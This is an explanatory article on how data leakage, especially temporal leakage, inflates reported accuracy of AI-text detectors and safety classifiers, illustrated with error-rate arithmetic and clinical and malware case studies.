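# Temporal leakage in testing classifiers for AI-generated and unsafe content

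## The classifiers, their error rates and the meaning of leakage

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A safety classifier flags harmful or rule-breaking material, such as a request for help building a weapon. Both are classifiers, which take in a text and return a label, usually based on a score between 0 and 1. Their developers often report accuracy close to 100%. Pangram, which sells detection to universities and businesses, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" on its home page, *AI Detector*. A figure like that can come from a good classifier or from a test that was too easy. One cause of an easy test is leakage, in which the classifier receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. In temporal leakage, that information comes from after the moment when the classifier is supposed to decide.

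Screening manuscripts is a typical use for a detector. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors in the position paper track of its 2026 meeting to write their papers substantially themselves, and the track's chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram's software. According to NeurIPS (2026), the software splits a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, gives each window a probability of containing AI text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. After a second pass with windows of about 100 words, and after considering the authors' own declarations, the chairs rejected 178 papers and demanded proof of human work for another 123.

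A company that runs a chatbot puts a safety classifier in front of it to check each prompt, and often another behind it to check each answer before the user sees it. The chatbot has its own safety training, but most deployed applications also need guardrails, according to *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025). A classifier can err by letting a dangerous request through (a miss) or by blocking a legitimate one (a false alarm), such as a nurse's question about which dose of a painkiller is lethal.

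### How developers build them

The most common method is to fine-tune a small language model, which means continuing its training on labeled examples. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 or 355 million parameters, is the standard choice for detectors. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a single output layer to RoBERTa and trained the whole network on texts labeled "human" or "machine". For each text, the network produces a probability, and training adjusts the weights to bring that probability closer to the label.

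Training doesn't specify which features matter, so the network will use whatever separates the two classes. Chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a detector can do well by measuring length. Length is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting what the classifier is meant to detect. To remove this shortcut, *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count.

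Guard models are safety classifiers that developers make by training large language models on prompts and answers that people or other language models have marked as safe or unsafe. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard started as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, WildGuard as a Mistral model of similar size, and the ShieldGemma family as Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that a traditional classifier of this kind never has access to the written safety policy and can only infer it from the examples.

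A different method needs no labelled training texts. It uses a language model to assign each word of a text a probability, given the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ) for a text of n words. If every word had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Text from current language models tends to have lower perplexity than human text, so a low value is evidence that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this kind, divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how much two language models' predictions differ. Choosing the threshold below which a text is flagged still requires texts of known origin.

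Finally, one can prompt a general language model to classify the text. This works well for safety filtering. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 filters from 17 developers and found that the best general models and the best specialised ones caught harmful content about equally often, though the specialised filters ran roughly five times faster. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also belongs in this group, since its user supplies the policy in writing. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. For detecting AI text, prompting performed much worse than fine-tuning in the comparison by Baidya and colleagues.

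### Counting the errors

A developer trains a classifier on one part of a collection of labelled texts, the training set, and holds back another part, the test set, to measure how well the classifier works. Baidya and colleagues split their texts at random, as is usual, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The classifier then gives each test text a score, and a threshold determines which texts are flagged.

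Suppose that a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, that a language model wrote 1,000 of them, and that a detector produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Human-written | 50 | 8,950 | 9,000 |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or detection rate, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is 50 out of 9,000, or about 0.6%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%.

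The 50 human texts in the "flagged" column are people's own writing, wrongly classified as AI-generated. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a prospective client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had marked her writing sample as machine-made. McGraw said she had written all of it herself.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a detector's flags are wrong, because it depends on the mix of texts. If only 100 of the 10,000 manuscripts are AI-written, the same detector catches 95 of them and flags 55 of the 9,900 human ones. Its accuracy rises to 99.4%, but more than a third of its flags are wrong. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, used this argument against a competitor whose false positive rate they put at 9.24%. In the same passage, they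 reported 99% accuracy for their own product. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, adds that either error rate is meaningless without the other. For example, a program that labels every text "human" has no false positives but misses all the AI-written texts.

Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human authors but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that users first cap one of the error rates, for example a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and then compare detectors under that cap. The size of the threshold's effect varies. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), raising the threshold of Pangram's detector from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of misses only from 10.5% to 13.8% on scientific abstracts that a language model had rewritten or newly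 written. Evidently, few of those abstracts scored between the two thresholds.

AUC summarises a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random target item scores higher than a random non-target item. If two AI texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two human texts score 0.7 and 0.1, the AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

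A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one public collection of human and machine texts and tested it on another. The AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1%, the detector caught only 4.2% of the machine texts, because many human texts from the unfamiliar collection had scores near the top. For anyone who has to act on individual flags, the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate is more informative than the AUC.

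### Leakage and distribution shift

All of these measures are only as reliable as the test set. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so the test score is too high. In the crudest case, the same essay is in both the training set and the test set, and a classifier can get it right by memorising it. The problem is milder when the two sets contain different essays by the same students on the same assignment.

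Temporal leakage is easier to overlook, because every text in the test set may be new to the classifier. Suppose a developer gathers human and AI texts from 2023 to 2026 and splits them at random. The detector is then trained on some texts from 2026 and tested on some from 2024. When it scores a 2024 text, it has already learned from two more years of topics, stock phrases and generators (the language models that produce AI text), which no detector available to an editor in 2024 could have done. The random split measures how well the detector classifies new texts from the period its training data covers, but the buyer wants to know how well it will classify manuscripts that arrive next month.

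The same thing can happen with safety classifiers. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. Once a new one circulates, people post variants of it, and a random split puts variants in both the training and test sets. The test then doesn't measure how well the classifier catches a jailbreak when it first appears, which is when the classifier matters most.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as when a company releases a new generator or a journal starts to receive papers from another field. Shift makes later use harder even if nothing was wrong with the original test, whereas leakage makes the test itself too easy. The distinction is not always this sharp. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test set does not represent the population that the claim is about, for example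 because someone left out the borderline cases. They treat a failure to carry over to a different population as a related but separate limitation.

In practice, leakage is hard to tell apart from a change in the generators, since both appear as a drop in performance on new data. Suppose a detector scores 99% in its developer's test and 85% on the following year's texts. Leakage may have inflated the first score, and the detector could never do better than 85% on texts it had no prior information about. Or the 99% may have been correct, and the generators have changed since. If the test leaked, retraining the detector and testing it the same way will produce another inflated score. If the generators changed, retraining on newer texts may restore the performance.

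*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this ambiguous sort. Its estimate of how many web pages contain AI text required the true positive rate of an open version of Pangram's detector. That rate was 0.899 on the available labelled English collections, but it fell to 0.725 when the researchers left out the test texts from a collection that had also supplied the detector's training data. Keeping those texts would have made the estimate of AI text on the web about 20% too low. Part of the drop is surely due to the detector's familiarity with the collection. But most of the remaining texts came from older generators, from around 2023, so shift probably accounts for some of it too, and the two rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

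The same detector's false positive rate also changed. Visokay and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Distribution shift is the more natural explanation here, because web pages contain many menus and templates that benchmark essays lack, and the false flags clustered within particular sites.

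Old text is often used to measure false positives because it is almost certainly human. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 18,467 abstracts that cancer journals had received before the release of ChatGPT and counted 40 false positives (0.22%). The label is less certain for recent text. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram's detector flagged no published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. They rightly don't call the latter false positives, since some of those abstracts may have been written with AI. But old text already existed when the detector was built, and much of it has been public for years, so the developers may have trained the detector on it as examples of human writing. If so, the count of false positives is too low.

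Pangram reported zero false positives on 25,996 student essays. Bender writes that perfect results usually point to a fault in the test, such as test data that got into training. Pangram's result is a reason to check for leakage, but it doesn't show that leakage occurred. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce no false positives on that many essays about 7% of the time, and a better detector would do so more often. Finding out whether the essays, or others from the same collection, were in the training data requires knowing the history of the data. Similarly, when a developer reports that a classifier is 99% accurate, further evidence is needed to show that the figure holds for material nobody had when they built it.

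## How information from the test set or the future enters a score

Much of the early work on leakage came out of data-mining competitions, where teams could win by exploiting traces that the organisers had accidentally left in the data. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model is supposed to predict) that should not legitimately be available. What is legitimate depends on the task, but *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple rule for predictions about the future. If a model makes a prediction at time t about an outcome that nobody can know until later, every input value must be one that somebody could have observed by time t, and nothing that happened after t may have changed it.

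Claudia Perlich, who worked on both papers, gives an example in *Predictive Models on Random Data*, an interview on the Data Skeptic podcast. Researchers at Amazon tried to predict which customers would buy jewellery from their purchases in other categories. The most likely buyers appeared to be people who had bought nothing else. Amazon had no records of people who had never bought anything, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery to be in the database. Holding back some customers as a test set would not have exposed the error, because the same was true of the held-back customers. Using time stamps fixes the error, because the model then predicts who will buy jewellery after a certain date from purchases made before it.

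Records dated after the cutoff must also be removed before the inputs are computed. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from their activity on a learning platform, writes this requirement as x = φ(F(R)), where R is the full set of records, F deletes those dated after the cutoff t, and φ turns the rest into inputs. If a developer counts how common each word is in a collection running to 2026, and only then cuts the collection at 2024 to test a "2024" detector, the developer has still used text from 2026.

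A web page's text can also be newer than the date assigned to it. Rosset and Perlich's group at IBM built a model to predict which companies would buy IBM products, using information up to a fixed date such as the end of 2006. They wanted to add text from the companies' websites but had only the current versions. Some of those sites mentioned Websphere, an IBM product, probably because the company had already bought it. The group deleted the obvious words and admitted that subtler traces might remain. Collecting "2019" web pages from today's web creates the same problem, because their owners may have edited them after 2019.

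The rule needs some adapting for AI-text detectors, because a detector doesn't forecast anything. The manuscript was finished before the editor opened it, so the outcome comes before the inputs. Nothing from after the editor's decision may influence the inputs, the training or the threshold. The same goes for a safety classifier that has to judge a prompt as it arrives.

### Eight types of leakage

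Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. The invented examples on the right show what each type would look like in a content classifier.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | A developer reports accuracy on the training texts |
| | Preprocessing both sets together | A developer copies rare unsafe prompts to balance the classes, then splits the data |
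| | Selecting features on both sets together | A developer picks telltale "AI words" by their frequency in the whole collection |
| | Duplicates | One jailbreak, posted on two forums, lands in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | (not subdivided) | A classifier of posts takes as input whether moderators later suspended the author |
| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | A detector trained on texts from 2026 faces test texts from 2024 |
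| | Dependence between training and test items | Both sets contain essays by the same students |
| | Sampling bias | The test set omits texts that a person wrote and a chatbot polished |

Even the crude errors at the top of the table are common. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites 45 of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes but reported only how well the model fitted the data it was trained on. It also cites 21 papers on premature birth that oversampled rare cases before splitting the data into training and test sets.

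Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of this kind from 17 fields. All of them reported leakage, and the errors they reported affected 294 papers in total. This count is a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Since Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, their survey shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of all papers have it.

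Kapoor and Narayanan's reanalysis of civil-war prediction shows more clearly how much leakage can matter. A search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which carried information across the split. Two had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost their advantage in three of the papers, and in the other their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

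The leaks also raised the simple models' scores, but by less, because a more flexible model can exploit a spurious pattern more fully. Twelve papers is a small sample, but this mechanism is general. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best, as well as raise every method's score. It can distort a comparison between a large fine-tuned detector and a simple one in the same way.

### Three dates

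The timing of an AI-text detector's test depends on three dates: when people wrote the human texts, when a company released the generator, and when the developer last trained the detector.

A journal might screen manuscripts in December 2026 with a detector last trained in June. Most of the human manuscripts would be newer than the detector. The AI manuscripts would be new too, but some would come from generators released before June and others from generators released after it. A test that is easy to assemble for the same detector might use student essays from 2019 as the human class and output from a 2024 chatbot as the AI class. The developer may have trained on those essays and almost certainly trained on output from that chatbot. Unlike the journal's manuscripts, the two classes would also be five years apart.

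Newly generated text can come from a generator released years ago. If a tester asks a 2023 chatbot for a thousand essays today, no detector will have been trained on them, but any recent detector will have learned the chatbot's style from earlier output. The essays are a fair test of whether a detector catches new text from known generators, but a poor test of whether it catches AI text in general.

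Companies also update their detectors with newer data, so a test set that was new to one version may be in the training data of the next, particularly if someone published it in between. A result free of leakage therefore applies only to the version tested.

Knowing the training date can help to separate leakage from distribution shift, since both can show up as a falling score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) deals with language models that "forecast" events they may already have read about. It argues that real forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the event, whereas memorised answers stop at the training cutoff (the date after which nothing entered the training data), so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff is a sign of leakage. Leakage may be greater than a small rise suggests, for instance because text about an event can take a while to get into training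 data. With detectors, a big generator release near the cutoff would also push errors up. The method should be safer on human texts alone, where errors have less reason to jump on a particular date.

### Routes into the score

Information leaks most directly when the same item is in both training and test data. Public text is often copied, especially jailbreak prompts, because people share the ones that work. Removing exact copies is easy, but it leaves reworded ones in the data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level, although the usual filters for shared word sequences had missed the overlap.

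More often, the training and test items differ but come from the same source. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a well-known chest X-ray study in which the researchers at first split their data by image instead of by patient, so the same patients appeared in training and testing. With text, the shared source might be an author, an assignment, a forum, or the prompt a developer gave the generator. If every AI essay in a collection answers the prompt "Write a 500-word essay about…", the detector can learn what that prompt tends to produce, and this will raise its score on a random split. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count such overlap as leakage when the claim is about data with the same dependence. A school that sets the same assignment every year could reasonably test a detector on essays about that assignment,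 but not on essays by last year's authors if the pupils are new.

Jailbreak variants pose the same problem even when every test prompt is new, because the classifier only has to recognise a template that has circulated for years.

A third route is the way people collect human text. If the human texts are old and the AI texts new, a text's age predicts its label. Something similar happened in a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer from mammograms, which Rosset and colleagues won. The patient's ID number, which should have been meaningless, was highly predictive: 36% of patients with numbers below 20,000 had a malignancy, against fewer than 2% of the others. The organisers later explained that they had combined cases from different periods to get more positive ones. Perlich thinks that models could infer an image's origin from its grey levels even without the ID number. Text can also reveal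 its age, since an essay with its date deleted still contains slang and references to events and products.

A detector trained this way would learn to treat a mention of a 2025 news story as evidence that a machine wrote the text. It would score very well on a test set with the same gap. In use, it would tend to flag people who write about current events and to miss AI text on older subjects. These errors mainly harm people who wrote their own text, and the test can't detect them because it contains no recent human texts.

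Tuning on the test data is a fourth route, and its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer runs a detector on 100 human texts and sets the threshold just above the highest score, so that the false positive rate on those texts is zero. A new text from the same source is as likely as any of the other 100 to have the highest score of the 101, so the expected false positive rate on new texts is 1 in 101, or about 1%. With 10,000 human texts it would be about 0.01%, so setting one threshold on a large test set does little harm. Trying dozens of model versions and reporting the one with the best test score is worse, because each version is another chance to score well by luck.

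Finally, the test items may have been in the pretraining data of the language model on which the developer built the classifier. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. A guard model can benefit directly if its underlying model was pretrained on a public safety benchmark along with the labels. For a fine-tuned detector, the pretraining data usually lacks the labels, but it may include old human essays from the test set and can't include newly generated AI essays. Familiarity then becomes another shortcut to the label "human". Contamination can instead make a detector based on perplexity look worse than it is. A model easily predicts text it has memorised, so a familiar human essay gets a low perplexity and resembles machine output.

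Developers often respond to worries about pretraining by keeping their test set private. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a language model can be exposed to the answers of a test, and argue that secrecy prevents only one of them, exposure to the items themselves. Their second type is exposure to the material the items were based on. For example, if a private set of dangerous prompts is based on published jailbreak reports, the model underlying the guard model may have been trained on those reports.

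### Both classes from the same period

Malware researchers encountered temporal leakage before AI-text detectors were in wide use. Published F1 scores of up to 0.99 suggested that Android malware detection was a solved problem, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that these scores were inflated. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flags that are correct.) They proposed three constraints on a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same span of time. The proportion of malware in the test must be close to the proportion in real use.

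The middle constraint is easy to overlook because a dataset can violate it even when every training app is older than every test app. For example, a researcher could train on apps from 2014 and test on apps from 2015 and 2016. If the test malware is all from 2015 and the harmless test apps are all from 2016, a classifier can tell them apart by which Android functions they use, since newer apps call newer functions.

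Pendlebury and colleagues applied their constraints to three classifiers from the literature, using 129,000 apps from a period of just over three years. Their results concern Android apps and classifiers from the 2010s, so they don't measure how much a text detector's score would drop today. The constraints have held up better than the results. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even classifiers that developers keep retraining may not perform consistently over time, so a good score in one test period doesn't guarantee a good score in the next.

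For text, the constraints would mean training on everything up to, for example, June 2026, then testing on human and AI texts from July, and again from August, with a realistic share of AI text each month. A gap between the training and test periods would also help, because news outlets will still be publishing near-identical articles in the first week of July about a story from the last week of June. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage in biomedical research, recommends such a gap in some settings to keep the periods from overlapping.

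### The dilemma of human text

Human texts from July are hard to get for this plan, because writing recent enough to be new to the detector may be AI-generated. Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can safely be labeled human, but it may be in the detector's training data, so the texts with the most reliable labels are also the most exposed to leakage.

A few wrong labels can make a detector's false positive rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 human text in 1,000. A tester collects 1,000 recent student essays labeled as human, but 10 of them were written by a chatbot. The detector flags nine or ten of those, plus about one of the human essays. The tester concludes that the false positive rate is about 1%, when it is 0.1%. A company whose detector did badly on recent text could blame wrong labels whether or not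 they were the cause, and the tester would have a hard time disproving it.

Some sources of human text partly avoid these problems. Some old writing was never public, such as school essays in a filing cabinet or manuscripts that a journal rejected in 2018. If the developer has had no access to these texts, they are human-written and new to the detector, though testing on them doesn't show how it treats the way people write now. Testers can also have people write under supervision, without access to a chatbot. This gives certain labels and current language, but it is expensive, and text written in an hour in an exam room is unlike what journals receive. Asking authors to declare that they used no AI is cheap but relies on their honesty. Using more than one of these sources seems the best a tester can do, because their weaknesses differ.

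The dilemma mostly doesn't affect safety classifiers. Whether a prompt asks for help with a poison doesn't depend on who wrote it or when, so people can label this week's prompts by reading them. They will disagree about borderline cases, but they can label new prompts as reliably as old ones.

### How much the numbers change

When some test items were in the training data, the reported accuracy is a weighted average:

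reported accuracy = w × accuracy on seen items + (1 − w) × accuracy on new items

where w is the share of the test set that the classifier has already seen. If w is 0.6, and the classifier gets 99% of the seen items and 80% of the new ones right, the reported figure is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 80% = 91.4%. The error rate on new items is 20%, more than twice the 8.6% that a reader would infer. And a reader who has only the 91.4% can't work backwards without knowing w. With the same 99% on seen items, a w of 0.8 would imply an accuracy of just 61% on new ones.

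The formula also limits how much of a score this kind of overlap can explain. Accuracy on seen items can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on new items must be at least (reported − w) / (1 − w). If reported accuracy is 99% and w is 0.6, accuracy on new items is at least 97.5%. If the classifier had seen 90% of the test set, it would still have to get at least 90% of the rest right. Repeated items alone can't give a bad detector 99% accuracy unless they make up nearly the whole test set. A shortcut such as the age of the texts can raise a bad detector's score that far because it helps with every item in the collection, including new ones.

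A small increase in the false positive rate can make a detector's flags much less reliable while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose an editor screens 10,000 texts, 5% of them AI-written, with a detector whose true positive rate is 95%. It correctly flags 475 of the 500 AI texts. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, as measured on old essays that the developer had trained on, it also flags about 10 of the 9,500 human texts, so about one flag in 50 is wrong. If the rate on new human writing is really 1%, it flags 95 human texts, and one flag in six is wrong. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.7% to 98.8%.

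## Case reports: clinical models that used information recorded too late

Medical researchers have examined temporal leakage more closely than most, because hospital records often show when someone entered each piece of information. The models in their case reports work on diagnoses, prescriptions and questionnaire answers instead of text, so the size of the errors is weak evidence of how large they would be in AI-text detectors or safety classifiers. But the same mistakes are possible with text, and some occur even with a time split, which means training only on older material and testing only on newer material.

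### Predicting deaths from billing codes

American hospitals bill for a stay using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has a code for every diagnosis. Staff finalise these codes only after the patient has left, so they aren't available when a model has to predict whether the patient will die in hospital, even though they look like ideal inputs. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, which turns out to be appendicitis. Several days later the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, a model would have had only the diagnosis of abdominal pain, whereas the finished record also lists the appendicitis, the shock and the cardiac arrest.

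Ramadan and colleagues tested how well the codes alone would "predict" death, without vital signs, laboratory results or medication. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three standard models: logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. The AUCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for random forest, higher than those of published models trained on the same database with many more kinds of input.

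The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for palliative care by 98. Brain death is a form of death, so its code contains the outcome. Doctors and families often choose palliative care when they already expect the patient to die, though not every patient who receives it dies in hospital. The same is true of do-not-resuscitate status, which was the most important input for XGBoost and the second most important for random forest.

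Other codes are harder to recognise as leaks. The 17th most important input for XGBoost was the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such a minor injury mainly when the patient is not in serious danger, so the code is a sign of survival. Someone who deleted only the codes for obviously fatal conditions would have kept it.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the late codes inflated the scores. That would require a second model trained only on diagnoses made by a certain point in the stay, and MIMIC stores the final codes without a history of changes. Some of the codes were surely legitimate, since a broken leg is obvious on arrival and a patient's diabetes is usually on file from an earlier visit. A model trained only on such codes would have scored lower than 0.97.

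Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often published models use these codes. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, sorted the results by citations per year, and went down the list until they had 100. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs.

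The researchers behind those 37 models could have learned about the problem from the database's documentation. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, the page on the table of codes, hospitals bill diagnoses on discharge, and "trained persons who read signed clinical notes" determine them. Ramadan and colleagues describe the documentation as an explicit warning, which is a little generous, since the page gives the timing but leaves readers to work out the implications. All 37 studies had a faulty input, but a study that used a few codes for chronic diseases may have gained very little from them.

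### Blood-pressure drugs as predictors of high blood pressure

The second case is less clear-cut because the inputs existed before the date of the prediction. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) used records covering almost 95% of Maine's population to predict who would develop high blood pressure. They trained an XGBoost model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people, 92,512 of whom were first diagnosed with hypertension in 2014. They then tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, 60,065 of whom were first diagnosed in 2015. The AUC was 0.917 on the first group and 0.870 on the second. Earlier models had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.81.

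Ye and colleagues attributed the improvement to predictors that others had ignored, and discussed diabetes, heart disease, depression and local income at length. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, a letter to the journal, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) looked up the ranking of predictors in Ye and colleagues' appendix. Five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan).

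The likely explanation is that some of the people in the study already had hypertension. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with an earlier hypertension diagnosis on record, but not people who were taking drugs for it. Their records apparently began in January 2013, so they had at most a year of data in which to find an earlier diagnosis for the first group. For example, a doctor might have diagnosed someone in 2010 and renewed their lisinopril prescription in 2013 without entering the diagnosis again. That person would count as healthy in 2013, and as a new case when a doctor entered the code in 2014. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with hypertension may have had no diagnosis on record, but they mention this as a reason the study might underestimate how common the disease is.

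In this case, the diagnosis was recorded too late, after treatment had begun. A model that identifies people already taking blood-pressure drugs can accurately predict who will get a hypertension code next year, but it doesn't help prevent the disease, which was the study's purpose. Lasko and colleagues warn about this subtler kind of leak, in which a treatment that has already started, such as antibiotics for sepsis, reveals the condition.

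It is unclear how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs. Doctors also prescribe all five for conditions such as heart failure, fluid retention or angina, and some people who took them for those conditions may have developed hypertension later. Age also made the task easier. Almost 60% of the people in the second group were under 35, and a model can get a good AUC on such a population largely by giving older people higher scores. Among people aged 65 or over, the AUC was only 0.744.

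Recalculating the AUC without the drugs, or without the people taking them, is the obvious way to settle the matter, and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new figure. The journal invited the corresponding author of the hypertension paper to reply but received no response. The 2018 paper describes the model as already deployed in Maine, and three of its authors were co-founders and shareholders of HBI Solutions, which develops predictive software for health care.

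Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues ran their own test on a different problem. Using public data on COVID-19 patients in Mexico, they predicted who would go into intensive care, with and without mechanical ventilation as an input. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, a loss of almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Precision, the share of flagged patients who went into intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. These drops alone don't prove leakage, since removing a good legitimate predictor also lowers the scores. Ventilation is a leak because patients usually go on a ventilator after they enter intensive care, so a model predicting admission shouldn't have this information.

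### Why the time splits didn't help

Both of the larger studies tested their models on later data. Ye and colleagues used data from the following year. Ramadan and colleagues sorted admissions by date, trained on the first 70%, tuned the models on the next 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. They also removed patients from the tuning and test sets if they had an admission in the training data, so that training on a patient's earlier admission couldn't improve the results. MIMIC's curators shift its dates to protect patients' privacy, and Ramadan and colleagues don't explain in their methods section how they ordered different patients, so their split may be only roughly chronological.

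Even a perfect time split would have made no difference. If the data is a table with one row per admission and one column per input, a time split only assigns rows to training or testing. This keeps later cases out of training, but it doesn't remove columns that reveal a case's own outcome. A brain death code predicts death as well in the test years as in the training years, because coders add it afterwards in both.

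Text classifiers could have the same problem. A safety classifier might be trained on posts from a forum's archive, where moderators have replaced the worst slurs with asterisks. The asterisks would predict the label "harmful" very well in posts from both 2024 and 2026, so a time split wouldn't reveal the problem. In use, the classifier would have to judge posts that moderators hadn't yet edited. Similarly, an AI-text detector might be tested on published papers, some of which disclose chatbot use in a statement that the journal requested during review. An editor screening new submissions wouldn't have that statement.

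Running a model in real conditions would expose some of these errors. A model that needs discharge codes would not have them on a patient's second day in hospital, and the forum classifier would miss slurs in uncensored posts. But it might not expose the error in the hypertension model, where the researchers took a newly recorded diagnosis to mean newly developed hypertension. That model's inputs are all available in practice, and doctors will go on entering some diagnoses late, so even a prospective test, in which the researchers fix the model first and wait for new cases, could reproduce an AUC near 0.87.

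Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers have to think through how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. The first claim seems slightly too strong, since they found the five drugs by ranking the inputs by importance, which is a statistical method. But they needed some medical knowledge to see what was wrong with using those drugs as predictors.

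### Labels computed from the inputs

In a third case, the label is calculated from a questionnaire score, so the date of the data is irrelevant. Two public datasets for autism screening contain people's answers to a ten-question form, a total score, a few personal details and a label for autistic traits. Published studies have reported model accuracies above 95% on these datasets. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) checked how the label relates to the score. In the toddler dataset, where no clinician's diagnosis was involved, all 728 children with a score above 3 had the label "yes", and all 326 others had the label "no".

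The second dataset covers 6,075 older children, teenagers and adults. Nobody with a score below 6 had a positive label, but 1,076 people with a score of 6 or more had a negative one, so Ben Ammar and Karamti call the rule approximate. A higher cut-off may well make it exact, because models given the score as an input made practically no errors on the two datasets combined.

Ben Ammar and Karamti then trained models on the combined data with three sets of inputs:

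| Inputs | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Personal details, answers and total score | 1.000 |
| Personal details and answers | 0.946 |
| Personal details only (age, sex, jaundice at birth, autism in the family) | 0.766 |

Removing only the total score wasn't enough, because a model can largely reconstruct it from the answers. Removing both the score and the answers cut the best model's advantage over guessing by almost half.

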